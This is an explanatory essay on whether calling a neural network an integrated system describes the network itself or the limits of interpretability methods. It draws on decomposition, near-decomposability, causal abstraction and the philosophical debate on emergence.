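# When a neural network is called an integrated system: a fact about the network or a limit of the tools?

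## What is an integrated system?

An integrated system is one whose behaviour does not divide among parts that each do a distinct job. In a clock, by contrast, the spring supplies the power and the escapement keeps time, and someone who knows what these parts do and how they connect knows how the clock works. The term comes from *Discovering Complexity* (1993), in which the philosophers of science Bechtel and Richardson studied how life scientists discover mechanisms. The idea matters now to people who study artificial neural networks, the programs behind present-day AI, because nobody designs the inner workings of these programs part by part.

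A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers, each made up of many small units called neurons. A neuron takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total on, usually after a simple adjustment such as turning negative totals into zero. The neurons' outputs for a given input are the network's activations. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations change. Language models also contain attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. For example, at the word "it", a head may fetch information from the noun that "it" stands for.

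Training is an automatic procedure that repeatedly adjusts a network's millions or billions of weights until its outputs come close to the desired ones. The designers choose how many layers there are and how they connect, but not what any particular neuron will do. Kästner and Crook point out in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that components take on specialised roles during training that programmers do not usually anticipate. Their example is CLIP, an image model that learned to match pictures with the text that accompanied them on the internet. Researchers could make CLIP classify an apple as a phone by sticking a paper label reading "phone" on it, and ordinary reliability testing had not revealed this.

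Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained network's internal workings produce its outputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's goal as the kind of explanation common in biology, which identifies the parts, what each one does, and how their organisation produces the behaviour. Outputs alone can't show which procedure a network uses, because different procedures can give the same outputs, as when two programs sort a list by different steps. The first difficulty is choosing the parts. Neurons, weights and attention heads are the obvious candidates because the architecture already separates them, but they often don't match any recognisable function.

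### Decomposition and localization

Decomposition means dividing a system into parts, each with its own operation, that together explain what the whole does. Localization means assigning an operation to a particular physical or computational part of the system, such as one neuron or one group of weights. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), applies both to neural networks and adds recomposition, which means building a working model from the parts one thinks one has found. Rabiza's example is a study by OpenAI researchers of the neurons that detect curves in the image classifier InceptionV1. The researchers set out to turn what they learned into an explicit algorithm and then implement it from scratch in a new network.

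Bechtel and Richardson present decomposition and localization as heuristics, working rules that often succeed and sometimes mislead. Both assume that nature is largely decomposable, and sometimes it is not. But the search for parts can also go wrong in a system that has them, if the investigator expects the wrong ones. Bechtel (1997), in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, discusses an example from Tim van Gelder, a critic of explanation by parts. James Watt's governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. As the engine speeds up, a spindle turns faster, two hinged arms swing outwards, and a linkage closes the steam valve a little. A computer doing the same job would measure the speed, compare it with a target, calculate a correction and move the valve. Van Gelder held that the computer has separate parts for separate operations and that the governor does not. Bechtel replied that the governor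 has them too, though they are not the ones a programmer would expect. The arms, for instance, turn speed into an angle, which the linkage can use. An engineer who looked inside the governor for the comparison step would not find it, and might wrongly conclude that the governor could not be divided into parts.

Not every way of dividing a network counts as decomposition in this sense. Engineers routinely prune networks, deleting weights that seem redundant. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes structural division of this kind, which follows the architecture, from semantic division, which preserves what the model computes. A pruned network can keep its accuracy on a validation set (examples held back for checking) and still behave differently on kinds of input that the set did not contain.

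Bechtel distinguishes three kinds of account that the search for parts can produce, and says research often moves from the first towards the last.

A simple localization attributes a whole ability to one component. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text, which helps explain the mislabelled apple. Saying that one of these neurons is where CLIP recognises phones would be a simple localization. Such claims are usually too crude, but Bechtel sees an advantage in them because new evidence quickly shows what is wrong with them.

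In complex localization, several components each handle part of an ability, and results flow in one direction. Bechtel describes an example that Jacobs, Jordan and Barto built in 1991. The task was to report either which letter was on display or where it was. Three separate networks competed to answer, and a gating network determined which of them responded to a given input. After training, one network handled location and another, which had an additional layer of neurons, handled identity, though nobody had assigned them these tasks.

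Suppose the letter network and the location network also sent signals to each other, so that a guess about the letter shifted the estimate of its position, and vice versa. Bechtel calls a system with this kind of feedback integrated. In his account, the components still carry out specific tasks. They have "first-order independence", which means that one can say what each of them does even though the others modulate it. His model case is the visual system of the macaque monkey, in which Felleman and van Essen identified 32 regions and roughly 300 sets of connections, about a third of all that are possible. Different regions still seem to specialise, some in colour and others in shape or movement.

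Calling a neural network's computation integrated can be a much stronger claim, the one in the definition at the start, that the network has no parts with operations of their own. In a single network that learned both letter tasks, for example, every neuron might contribute to both answers, and each neuron's contribution might change with the state of all the others. Describing what one neuron does would then require describing the whole network. Disputes about interpretability concern this sense of "integrated system", and heavy feedback is not enough to establish it. Burnston's *Getting over Atomism* uses the term "holist inference" for the step from a system's complexity and sensitivity to context to the conclusion that it does not decompose. *Discovering Complexity* similarly separates the two ideas, covering integrated mechanisms directly after complex localization and "emergent" phenomena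 in interconnected networks in a later part of the book.

### Near-decomposability

Most systems lie somewhere between complete separation and complete mixture. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) introduced the usual way of describing this middle ground. A system is nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are much weaker than those within them, but not negligible. Simon concluded that each subsystem behaves almost independently of the rest over a short period, while over a long period the rest affects it only in aggregate, so the details inside the other subsystems make no difference.

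His illustration is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Write *r<sub>ij</sub>* for the rate at which heat flows between cubicles *i* and *j* per degree of difference between them. If all the cubicles have the same heat capacity, the temperature *T<sub>i</sub>* of cubicle *i* changes at the rate

d*T<sub>i</sub>*/d*t* = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *r<sub>ij</sub>* (*T<sub>j</sub>* − *T<sub>i</sub>*).

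The table of all the *r<sub>ij</sub>* then shows whether the building is nearly decomposable. Here is one with invented numbers, for a room A of three cubicles and a room B of two:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 90 | 80 | 2 | 1 |
| **A2** | 90 | – | 85 | 0 | 2 |
| **A3** | 80 | 85 | – | 3 | 2 |
| **B1** | 2 | 0 | 3 | – | 95 |
| **B2** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 95 | – |

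The large numbers form two blocks along the diagonal, one for each room, and everything outside the blocks is close to zero. In a second building the same total amount of interaction is spread evenly:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | – | 35 | 37 | 36 | 34 |
| **2** | 35 | – | 38 | 36 | 35 |
| **3** | 37 | 38 | – | 37 | 36 |
| **4** | 36 | 36 | 37 | – | 36 |
| **5** | 34 | 35 | 36 | 36 | – |

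No reordering of the rows and columns produces blocks here. According to the equation, temperature differences within a room of the first building die out more than twenty times as fast as the difference between the two rooms. One thermometer per room is then enough to describe the whole building for a long time. In the second building, all differences fade at nearly the same rate, so every cubicle drifts towards the average of the whole building without any group of cubicles first settling at a temperature of its own.

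Near-decomposability comes in degrees. Simon sets a small number, ε, as the ceiling for entries outside the blocks, and the lower the ceiling, the fewer systems qualify. He thought that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny fraction of all conceivable systems but are common in nature, where evenly linked systems are much rarer, because complex things evolve faster when they can form out of stable pieces. That reason does not apply directly to neural networks, since training adjusts all the weights together instead of assembling finished pieces. Evenly linked systems also exist in practice. Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, point to regular networks of simple nodes, in which nothing nearly decomposable lies between the single node and the behaviour of the whole.

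It is also unclear whether weak interaction is the right thing to look for. White (2016), in *Decomposing complexity*, a thesis on biochemical pathways, argues that it is not, and that Bechtel and Richardson overstate how much trouble feedback causes for studying parts in isolation. White's test is whether the causal laws a part obeys on its own still hold inside the whole. Two parts could influence each other strongly and still pass this test, but White does not think pathways generally pass it, because their local laws depend so much on context.

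### Features, and the tools for finding them

For a neural network, the rows of such a table need not be neurons, and much interpretability work starts from features instead. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as the presence of a curve or a positive tone. Early research on image classifiers suggested that single neurons encode features like "red" or "vertical edge". Researchers came to doubt this for larger models, and many now think that a feature is often a direction in the network's activations, meaning a particular pattern of activity across many neurons. Williams and colleagues warn that "feature" sometimes refers to the property in the world and sometimes to the pattern inside the model.

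Superposition occurs when a layer stores more features than it has neurons. A layer of a thousand neurons has room for only a thousand directions exactly at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are almost at right angles. Features stored along those directions interfere with each other only a little, but each neuron takes part in many features. A table of interactions between neurons could therefore show no blocks even if a table of interactions between features showed them clearly.

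A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network meant to undo this overlap. Researchers train it to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, hoping that each entry will correspond to one feature. The reconstruction error is the part of the activations that the sum fails to reproduce.

Ablation, the oldest of these methods in spirit, means switching off or altering a component and seeing how the output changes. If the network loses one ability and keeps the others, the component presumably had something to do with the lost one. Psychologists have treated a double dissociation, in which damage in one place impairs ability X but not Y and damage in another impairs Y but not X, as a sign of two separate pathways. Plaut and colleagues obtained double dissociations from a single neural network in 1996, so the pattern alone does not prove that the pathways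 are separate. Bechtel accepts this, but adds that damage can have such different effects only because different regions of the network do different things.

With any of these methods, researchers may fail to find parts with distinct jobs. The neurons may have no clear roles, the dictionary entries may make no sense, and every ablation may degrade everything a little. Povich and Craver note that we can fail to predict a whole from its parts because our knowledge is limited. They distinguish this from a gap in the causal structure of the world, which would be much rarer, if it exists at all. An integrated network would not need such a gap, because its individual neurons and weights would still fully determine what it does. But the same doubt arises about whether anything between the single neuron and the whole network does a job of its own. When researchers report that a computation is integrated,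 they may have discovered that the network has no such parts, or they may only have failed to find them with their tools.

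## What exactly is claimed when a network computation is called integrated?

Calling a network computation "integrated" can therefore be a claim about the network or a report on a search. The two are easy to confuse, but writing both out in full makes the difference clear.

Let X be a set of inputs, such as all the sentences in some collection of English text. Let D be a class of decompositions, meaning all the ways of dividing the network into parts of some stated kind. Researchers can rebuild the computation from the parts in a decomposition, run the rebuilt version on an input and compare it with the original. Let e be the largest error they will accept. On the ontological reading, the claim is:

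> No decomposition in D reproduces the network's computation on X with an error of e or less.

On the method-limit reading, it is:

> Researchers searched with methods M<sub>1</sub> to M<sub>k</sub>, and none returned a decomposition in D with an error of e or less on X.

The ontological claim covers every decomposition in D, including those nobody has thought to try. The method-limit claim covers only *k* searches, and anyone can check it against the experimental records. If the ontological claim is true, so is the method-limit claim, for any methods that measure their errors correctly. The method-limit claim implies the ontological claim only if the methods together rule out all of D, which is feasible when D is small or when one argument eliminates many decompositions at once.

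### Parts of a stated kind

Any network can be split into its individual weights, and putting them back together reproduces the network exactly. If single weights counted as parts, no network would be integrated, so people who disagree about integration must mean functional parts, components that do an identifiable job. But "identifiable job" is still too vague to define D.

Research on parameter decomposition, which divides a network's weights into components, shows what a definition could look like. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a network's weights as a single vector, one long list of numbers, with no obvious division into parts. The method looks for components that meet four conditions. The components must add up to the original weights. As few as possible should matter for the output on any particular input. Those that matter must be enough to produce that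 output, whichever of the others are also present. Each component should involve as little computational machinery as possible.

Together these conditions rule out trivial answers. Single weights add up correctly and could hardly be simpler, but a typical input needs a huge number of them at once. The whole network, treated as one component, meets the first three conditions but fails on simplicity. The list of conditions has changed. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) describes an earlier method that penalised components for spreading over more layers than necessary. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) had three conditions, and any set of components that met them counted by definition as the network's mechanisms. Some sets could meet those three conditions and fail the longer 2026 list, so a researcher who reports that a network has no such components needs to state which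 conditions were used.

### Four inputs and one bit

A very small function shows how much depends on D. Let *f* take four binary inputs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and let it equal 1 when at least two of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Now look for parts of the following kind. Choose a group of two or three inputs, compute a single bit from them, and work out the answer from that bit and the remaining inputs. For the group {*a*, *b*}, this means finding functions *G* and *H* such that

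*f*(*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*) = *H*(*G*(*a*, *b*), *c*, *d*).

Groups of one are of no interest, because a single input could simply pass on its own value.

Engineers who design digital circuits have a test for this, which goes back to work by Ashenhurst in 1959. The lecture slides *Functional Decomposition* (2003), adapted from material by Mishchenko, set it out. Draw a table of *f* with one column for each setting of the group and one row for each setting of the other inputs, then count the different columns. With the inputs grouped two and two:

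| | *ab* = 00 | *ab* = 01 | *ab* = 10 | *ab* = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***cd* = 00** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ***cd* = 01** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ***cd* = 10** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ***cd* = 11** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two middle columns are the same, which leaves three different ones. With the inputs grouped three and one:

| | *abc* = 000 | 001 | 010 | 100 | 011 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
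| ***d* = 0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ***d* = 1** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Again there are three. Since *f* treats all its inputs alike, the other five pairs and the other three triples give the same tables.

If *G* gives the same bit for two settings of the group, *H* must give the same answer for both, whatever the remaining inputs are, so their columns must be identical. A bit has only two values, so there can be at most two different columns. Three different columns therefore rule out every choice of *G* and *H*. This proves an ontological claim, with D as the ten groupings, X as all sixteen inputs and e as zero, so no better tool can find a one-bit split of *f*.

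Other functions do pass the test. In the slides' example, the answer depends on *a* and *b* only through whether they are equal. If they are equal, the answer is 1 when *c* is 0, and if they differ, it is 1 when *c* equals *d*. The table therefore has two different columns, and the group's bit records whether *a* and *b* match. Curtis generalised the test in 1962. A group can pass its information through *k* bits exactly when the table has at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> different columns. Two bits allow four columns, so *f* does split if the group may pass on two bits instead of one.

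If addition is allowed, *f* is easy to take apart, because it adds the four inputs and outputs 1 if the total is at least 2. Each input separately contributes its own value to the total, and a threshold turns the total into the answer. A neuron that adds up its inputs already does most of this. The claim that *f* has no parts is therefore proved for one vocabulary of parts but false for a vocabulary that includes addition. Addition makes the difference because the sum *a* + *b* takes three values, one for each distinct column in the tables, and a single bit can hold only two.

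These results concern the function *f*, and only the negative one carries over to every network that computes *f*. If a pair of inputs affected a network's answer only through one bit, *f* would split in a way that the table rules out. The positive result may not hold for a given network, because the network could have memorised the sixteen answers instead of adding anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer, on a stated distribution of data. In the ontological claim, "reproduces the network's computation" has to include the intermediate steps, because otherwise the sum and threshold would count as a decomposition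 of a network that memorised the answers.

### How much error, and on which inputs

Whether *f* splits can depend on the value of e. Let *G* equal 1 if *a* or *b* is 1, and 0 otherwise. A scheme that uses only this bit from *a* and *b* answers "*c* or *d*" when *G* is 1 and "*c* and *d*" when *G* is 0. It is right on fifteen of the sixteen inputs and fails only when *a* and *b* are 1 and *c* and *d* are 0. If one error in sixteen is acceptable, *f* splits.

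Decompositions of real networks always leave some error, so nearly every network would be integrated if the error tolerance e were zero, and none would be if e were large enough. The claim also depends on whether e limits the worst error on any input or the average error over all inputs. The claim that no decomposition has a small average error is stronger, because a decomposition that fails badly on a few inputs can still do well on average.

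Simon's ceiling ε on the interactions between subsystems plays a similar role, and his chemical example shows that the choice of ε affects which parts one finds as well as whether one finds any. The covalent bonds within a molecule typically have energies of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, while hydrogen bonds have about 10. If ε is just below the strength of a covalent bond, a substance divides into its molecules, but if ε is below 10, two molecules joined by a hydrogen bond would no longer count as separate.

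The choice of X can reverse the answer in the same way. If *a* and *b* are never both 1 while *c* and *d* are both 0, the one-bit scheme above makes no mistakes. Parameter decomposition methods test which components matter on the training data, so by themselves they don't show how the network works on other inputs.

A subtler problem arises when a computation splits into separate contributions from its inputs within each small range of inputs but not over all of them. For example, max(*x*, *y*) equals *x* wherever *x* is larger and *y* wherever *y* is larger, so within either range it is a sum of separate contributions, one of which is zero. No such sum works for all inputs. If max(*x*, *y*) were always equal to *g*(*x*) + *h*(*y*), its values of 0, 1 and 1 at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) would force its value at (1, 1) to be 2, but that value is 1.

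In a network whose neurons turn negative totals into zero, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, as long as the same neurons stay active. When a neuron switches on or off, the weights in that sum change. The claim that every range of inputs has a decomposition is therefore much weaker than the claim that one decomposition works for every range, and someone can accept the first while denying the second. Philosophers disagree about whether a collection of decompositions, each valid in its own context, is enough to give a system parts.

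### A class that is too wide

D can also fail by including too much, even if it leaves out single weights. This problem arises in causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. Researchers run the network on two inputs, then copy the activations thought to hold one of the algorithm's intermediate values from one run into the other. The network passes if its output consistently changes as the algorithm predicts. Since a value may be spread over many neurons, researchers first apply an alignment map, a reversible transformation of the activations that is meant to gather the value in one place.

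*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that any network can be matched to any algorithm if any reversible map is allowed, under fairly mild assumptions, such as that different inputs produce different activations. In its experiments, flexible maps perfectly matched language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, to an algorithm for working out who receives something in a sentence. So if D contains every reversible map, the ontological claim is false of practically every network, and we learn nothing from finding an algorithm's parts in one.

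Most researchers allow only linear maps, so the theorem does not apply. False discoveries are still possible, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features*. They imagine a language model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects, then add one neuron that registers whether the subject is a man or a woman. This neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. They choose a direction halfway between the neuron and the direction that controls the verb, and swap activations along it between a sentence about a man and a sentence about a woman.

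In an invented example, the idle neuron is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and the verb direction is −0.5 for a singular subject and +0.5 for a plural one. Both subjects are singular, so the two sentences differ by 2 on the idle neuron and by 0 on the verb direction. The swap splits the difference equally between the two, which moves the verb direction up by 1, from −0.5 to +0.5, so the model writes "are" instead of "is". The test appears to show that the subject's gender controls the verb, though it doesn't in the model's normal operation. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a finding a parasite feature, and found real ones in pretrained models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

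A parasite feature would technically refute the ontological claim, even though the network would be as integrated as before. To exclude such features, D must also require that what a part registers and what it influences belong together in the network's normal operation. Sutter, Yao and colleagues admit that this is hard to define for a deep network.

The 2025 theorem also provides a case in which the method-limit claim is true and the ontological claim is false. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) points out that Sutter, Minder and colleagues had great difficulty finding some of the maps that they knew must exist, and that even multi-layered reversible networks failed to learn them. Someone who had run only those searches, without knowing the theorem, would have been right that the methods failed to find the maps but wrong to conclude that no such maps existed.

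### The precedent of emergence

Philosophers have had a similar argument about emergence, the idea that some properties of wholes go beyond what their parts can explain. According to Burnston's *Mechanistic decomposition and reduction in complex, context-sensitive systems*, emergence is ontological if it is a feature of the world, and epistemic if the apparent gap between levels comes from limits on human classification, imagination or computing resources. There is also an uncontroversial sense in which any working mechanism is more than the sum of its parts. Povich and Craver illustrate it with two stacked toothpicks, which can catapult a raisin although neither toothpick can do so alone.

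The two positions are easy to confuse. C. D. Broad, whose 1925 book is the most developed early defence of emergence, held that some properties of a whole "cannot, even in theory, be deduced" from complete knowledge of its components in isolation or in other wholes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* notes that Broad used an epistemological criterion, what people could deduce, for a condition he meant to be metaphysical. A researcher who concludes that a network has no parts because they found none makes a similar move with weaker evidence, since Broad required complete knowledge of the components.

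In 1948 Hempel and Oppenheim argued that a property of an object is emergent only relative to a theory, a rule for what counts as a part, and a class of attributes that one may use to describe the parts. The property is emergent if one cannot use the theory to deduce it from that description. The rule for parts matters because the volume of a brick wall is the sum of the volumes of its bricks but not of its molecules. The class of attributes has to leave some out because, as Grelling had pointed out, one property of hydrogen is that it forms a transparent liquid when suitably combined with oxygen. If such properties are included, nothing about water is emergent. The theory matters because a chemist can predict from the arrangement of the atoms that a solution of sarco-lactic acid rotates polarized light, but only with the law that one asymmetric carbon atom in a molecule has this effect.

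They also rejected the view that nobody could predict such properties before observing them. Mendeleev predicted the existence and several properties of germanium in 1871, fifteen years before its discovery. They concluded that emergence "is not an ontological trait inherent in some phenomena" but reflects the extent of our knowledge at a given time, and that belief in absolute emergence encourages a resignation that stifles research.

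Much of this applies to neural networks. The rule for parts and the class of attributes correspond to D, and the theories available at the time correspond to the methods M<sub>1</sub> to M<sub>k</sub>. Allowing any attribute makes emergence impossible, just as allowing any map makes integration impossible. But Hempel and Oppenheim moved too quickly from "relative" to "relative to our knowledge". Their conclusion fits cases where theory or tools fell short, such as the behaviour of sarco-lactic acid, which a new law can make predictable. It does not fit a result that holds for a fixed kind of part however much anyone learns, such as the fact that two inputs of *f* cannot act through a single bit.

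In 1962, Simon wrote that "an in-principle reductionist may be at the same time a pragmatic holist". He thought that a complex whole is more than the sum of its parts only in the sense that inferring its properties from theirs is not trivial. A reductionist of this kind could believe that a network has a decomposition in D that nobody can work out, and would give most integrated-system verdicts the method-limit reading. Wimsatt, in *Complexity and Organization*, observed that philosophers and scientists could all agree with Simon's remark and draw different lessons from it. Simon himself suspected that important systems without his kind of hierarchy might largely escape observation and understanding. If he was right, the successful decompositions in science are a biased sample, and their number is a poor guide to how many systems have parts.

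Some writers treat integration as a fact about the system itself. *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences*, a follow-up to a 2013 paper by Silberstein and Chemero, argues that context and global constraints defeat decomposition in most complex biological systems, and that this "is not an artifact" of the methods used to study them. Burnston separates two ways of defending such a position. The first defines emergence as a certain kind of complexity, which makes every sufficiently complex system emergent by definition and leaves nothing to argue about. The second argues from scientific practice that emergence best explains why scientists keep needing separate descriptions for separate levels. A verdict about a neural network that rests on failed searches for parts is an argument from practice, and those searches could have failed because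 the network has no separable parts or because the tools were too weak to find them.

### Is the claim still about the network?

Once the ontological claim names a D, one might doubt that it is ontological, because someone chose D and a different choice could have produced the opposite result, as it did for *f*.

The case for doubting that integration is purely a fact about the network draws on *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. If causal explanation is only about control, meaning what would happen if one changed this or that, then even the strangest alignment map is acceptable, because it gives perfect control over the network in the algorithm's terms. The causal facts then do not favour one class of maps over another. Preferring "natural" parts requires some further reason, and what counts as a good explanation depends partly on the goals, interests and background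 knowledge of the people who want it. On this view, "the network is integrated" partly describes the investigators, who wanted one kind of part and might have accepted another.

The objection to this view is that once D, e and X are fixed, only the network determines whether a decomposition exists. Similarly, whether 35 divides evenly depends on the divisor, but it is a fact about 35 that it divides by 5 and not by 6. The objection seems right for the full claim, which specifies D, e and X. But the bare statement that a network is integrated, like the statement that 35 does not divide evenly, has no definite meaning until these are specified.

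Some choices of D are also better than others because of facts about the network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* also makes this point. Explanations usually have to cover untested cases, and an algorithm helps with those only if the network encodes it in a way native to how it works, so that new inputs fall into the same pattern. The paper cites experiments by Huang and colleagues, who used only linear maps and found that locating a model's intermediate values helped them predict its answers on new variants of a task, such as asking whether a price lies in a given range when the price is in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. If parts of one kind support such predictions and parts of another kind do not, the difference is a fact about the network. An ontological claim is most informative when its D consists of parts that would support such predictions.

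A result can sometimes be stated so that it depends less on any particular vocabulary. The tables for *f* prove that there is no one-bit split. They also prove that if *a* and *b* affect the answer only through some shared channel, that channel must be able to carry at least three different values, whether it carries bits, sums or anything else.

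## Do the arguments that neural networks lack separable parts succeed?

The proof that *f* has no one-bit split used a table with sixteen entries. Nobody could write out such a table for a language model, because its possible inputs include every text up to a certain length. People who think large networks lack separable parts therefore rely on more general arguments. Some argue from a network's size, others from the difficulty of predicting what it will do. Philosophers of neuroscience have argued similarly about brains, based on how much each part's behaviour depends on its surroundings. If any of these arguments worked, it would support the ontological reading without relying on the failure of a particular tool.

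The opposite view also starts from an assumption, so neither view is the default. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as guided by the belief that networks have a mechanistic description people can understand, and proposes that theorists help formalise the field's core assumptions.

### Size and complexity

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that modern networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact through many weak connections. Scientists rarely explain such systems by starting from the smallest parts. Meteorologists do not track every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists try to explain a thought neuron by neuron.

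Their most specific argument is about length. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is perhaps a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, a ratio of at least a billion to one. They reason that if a paragraph were enough, the model could probably have been orders of magnitude simpler. Longer summaries would still leave out the rare cases that no simple rule handles correctly, and those cases are often the dangerous ones.

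The claim about length is plausible, since a network that stores many unrelated facts can hardly have a description shorter than the facts. But a system can be impossible to summarise and still easy to divide. Suppose a machine is made of 1,000 boxes, each with ten binary inputs of its own and one binary output, and a coin toss fixed the output for each of a box's 1,024 possible inputs. A full description takes 1,024,000 bits, and almost certainly no description is much shorter, because coin tosses have no pattern to exploit. Yet anyone can describe, test or replace one box without knowing anything about the other 999. The function *f* is the reverse case, because it has a one-line description, "at least two of the four inputs are 1", but no one-bit split.

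Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a measure that distinguishes an explanation's length from its division into parts. They count the bits needed to describe a model's parts and their connections, and separately the bits needed to correct the description's errors. The best explanation is the shortest one whose errors stay below a limit that the user sets. Each part's description must also be detailed enough to rebuild that part approximately, because otherwise "a mathematical function" would count as a description of any component. By this measure a long explanation is worse than a short one, but it can still consist of parts that people read one at a time.

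Gauderis and colleagues also illustrate how separable parts can stay hidden, using a hypothetical model that identifies both an animal and its colour. The two computations look entangled in the model's original layout, but a restructured version with the same outputs has two separate pathways. The example shows only that this is possible. Matching outputs would also not be enough to show that the original network worked in two pathways, just as a sum and a threshold do not explain a network that memorised *f*.

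Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about rare cases is harder to answer. If the description of every box needed a long list of exceptions, and each exception depended on what several other boxes were doing, the machine would be close to an integrated system, however neat the boxes looked at first. They give examples that point this way. Researchers studying BERT, an early language model, saw a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron, but the pattern vanished when they used sentences from a different dataset. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of components that handled a specific task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and the group did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In both cases the first description of a part was wrong or incomplete, but neither case shows that the exceptions have no pattern of their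 own.

The comparison with weather supports these arguments less than it seems to, because forecasters ignore molecules but follow fronts and storms, which are larger parts of the atmosphere. Dmitry makes the point more generally in the LessWrong post *against blanket arguments against interpretability*. Engineers can work out whether a bridge will stand by treating it as balls and rods, without knowing how the crystals in the steel are arranged, because the small scale affects the large one only through a few quantities such as strain and heat. Dmitry suggests that networks may have similar levels, with simple circuits at the bottom and representations of chess positions or grammar higher up.

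Some complex systems lack this kind of layering. In turbulent water, eddies of all sizes feed into one another, with no gap between the small scale and the large. We cannot tell whether a network is more like the bridge or the water just from knowing that it is a complex system. Dmitry rates none of the suggestions in the post as more than 50% likely.

Hendrycks and Hiscott reject a particular class of parts, D, made up of neurons and small circuits, but they do not hold that networks have no parts. They recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to characteristics such as honesty, and then strengthens or weakens them. To the extent that researchers can strengthen one characteristic without disturbing others, the network is separable in that respect.

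They also point out that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, and infer that we learn much less from individual components than from the organisation between them. But we would expect a tightly integrated system to fail when it loses a large piece. The models' robustness suggests that layers duplicate each other's work, or that each adds a small and fairly independent contribution.

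Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest two possible reasons why sparse autoencoders have disappointed. Some concepts may be "distributed too widely across the network", or the model's operations may not rest on a neat set of human-understandable concepts. If the first is right, the concepts are there and the tool misses them. The second is a claim about the network itself, though a limited one, because a network could have separable parts whose jobs match no human concept. They do not choose between the two, and the evidence they cite does not settle which is right.

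### Computations without a shortcut

A process is computationally irreducible if no method can predict its outcome much faster than running it step by step. A single planet's motion around a star is reducible, because a formula gives its position centuries ahead. The standard examples of irreducible processes are cellular automata. In the simplest kind, each row of black and white cells produces the next, and each cell's new colour depends only on its own colour and those of its immediate neighbours. Some rules produce patterns so intricate that the only known way to find the thousandth row is to work out the 999 before it.

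Wolfram's *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024) treats irreducibility as the key to how trained systems work. According to Wolfram, training finds some complicated process that happens to give the right results, rather than building a mechanism for the task, much as someone can build a wall by fitting together whatever stones are lying around instead of shaping bricks. The best explanation of the wall's particular pattern is then that those were the stones available.

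Wolfram supports this with experiments on very simple systems. In one, each position in a grid follows one of two cellular automaton rules, and the aim is a pattern that starts from one black cell and dies out after exactly 50 steps. A program repeatedly changes the rule at one random position and discards the change if it makes the result worse. The program succeeded again and again, with a different arrangement each time. Most of the arrangements produced messy patterns that happened to last 50 steps. Wolfram could build a tidy solution by hand, with a single instance of the second rule in the right spot, but the random process does not normally find it.

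This result gives reason not to expect parts in a network just because its task has an orderly solution, since training may have found a different one. It does not show that the messy solutions have no parts. That conclusion would need a further argument that a solution without a shortcut lacks parts.

Cellular automata make it doubtful that a system must lack separable parts if it has no general explanation in human terms. A cellular automaton consists entirely of separate cells, each following a rule short enough to write on one line. Wolfram accepts that one can trace every step of such a system, and denies only that this will lead to a general explanation in human terms. But these identical cells are parts in the same sense as a network's single weights, whereas the dispute is about functional parts.

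Whether a system can be predicted without simulating every step is a separate question from whether it has parts. Suppose two irreducible automata run side by side from different starting rows, without affecting each other, and a third device reports whether their middle cells match after a million steps. Nobody knows a quick way to get the answer, but the machine has three parts with three different jobs. In contrast, the evenly linked building in Simon's heat example has no rooms, yet a formula gives the temperature of every cubicle at any later time without simulating the steps in between.

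The same distinction applies to *The limited upside of interpretability*, a post that uses irreducibility to argue against relying on interpretability for safety. The post claims that, in general, the best way to predict how an advanced AI will interact with its environment is to let it run. This may well be true, but it is also true of a chess program written by hand in well-documented modules, since the usual way to find out its next move is to run it. The post also allows that coarser models may make robust predictions.

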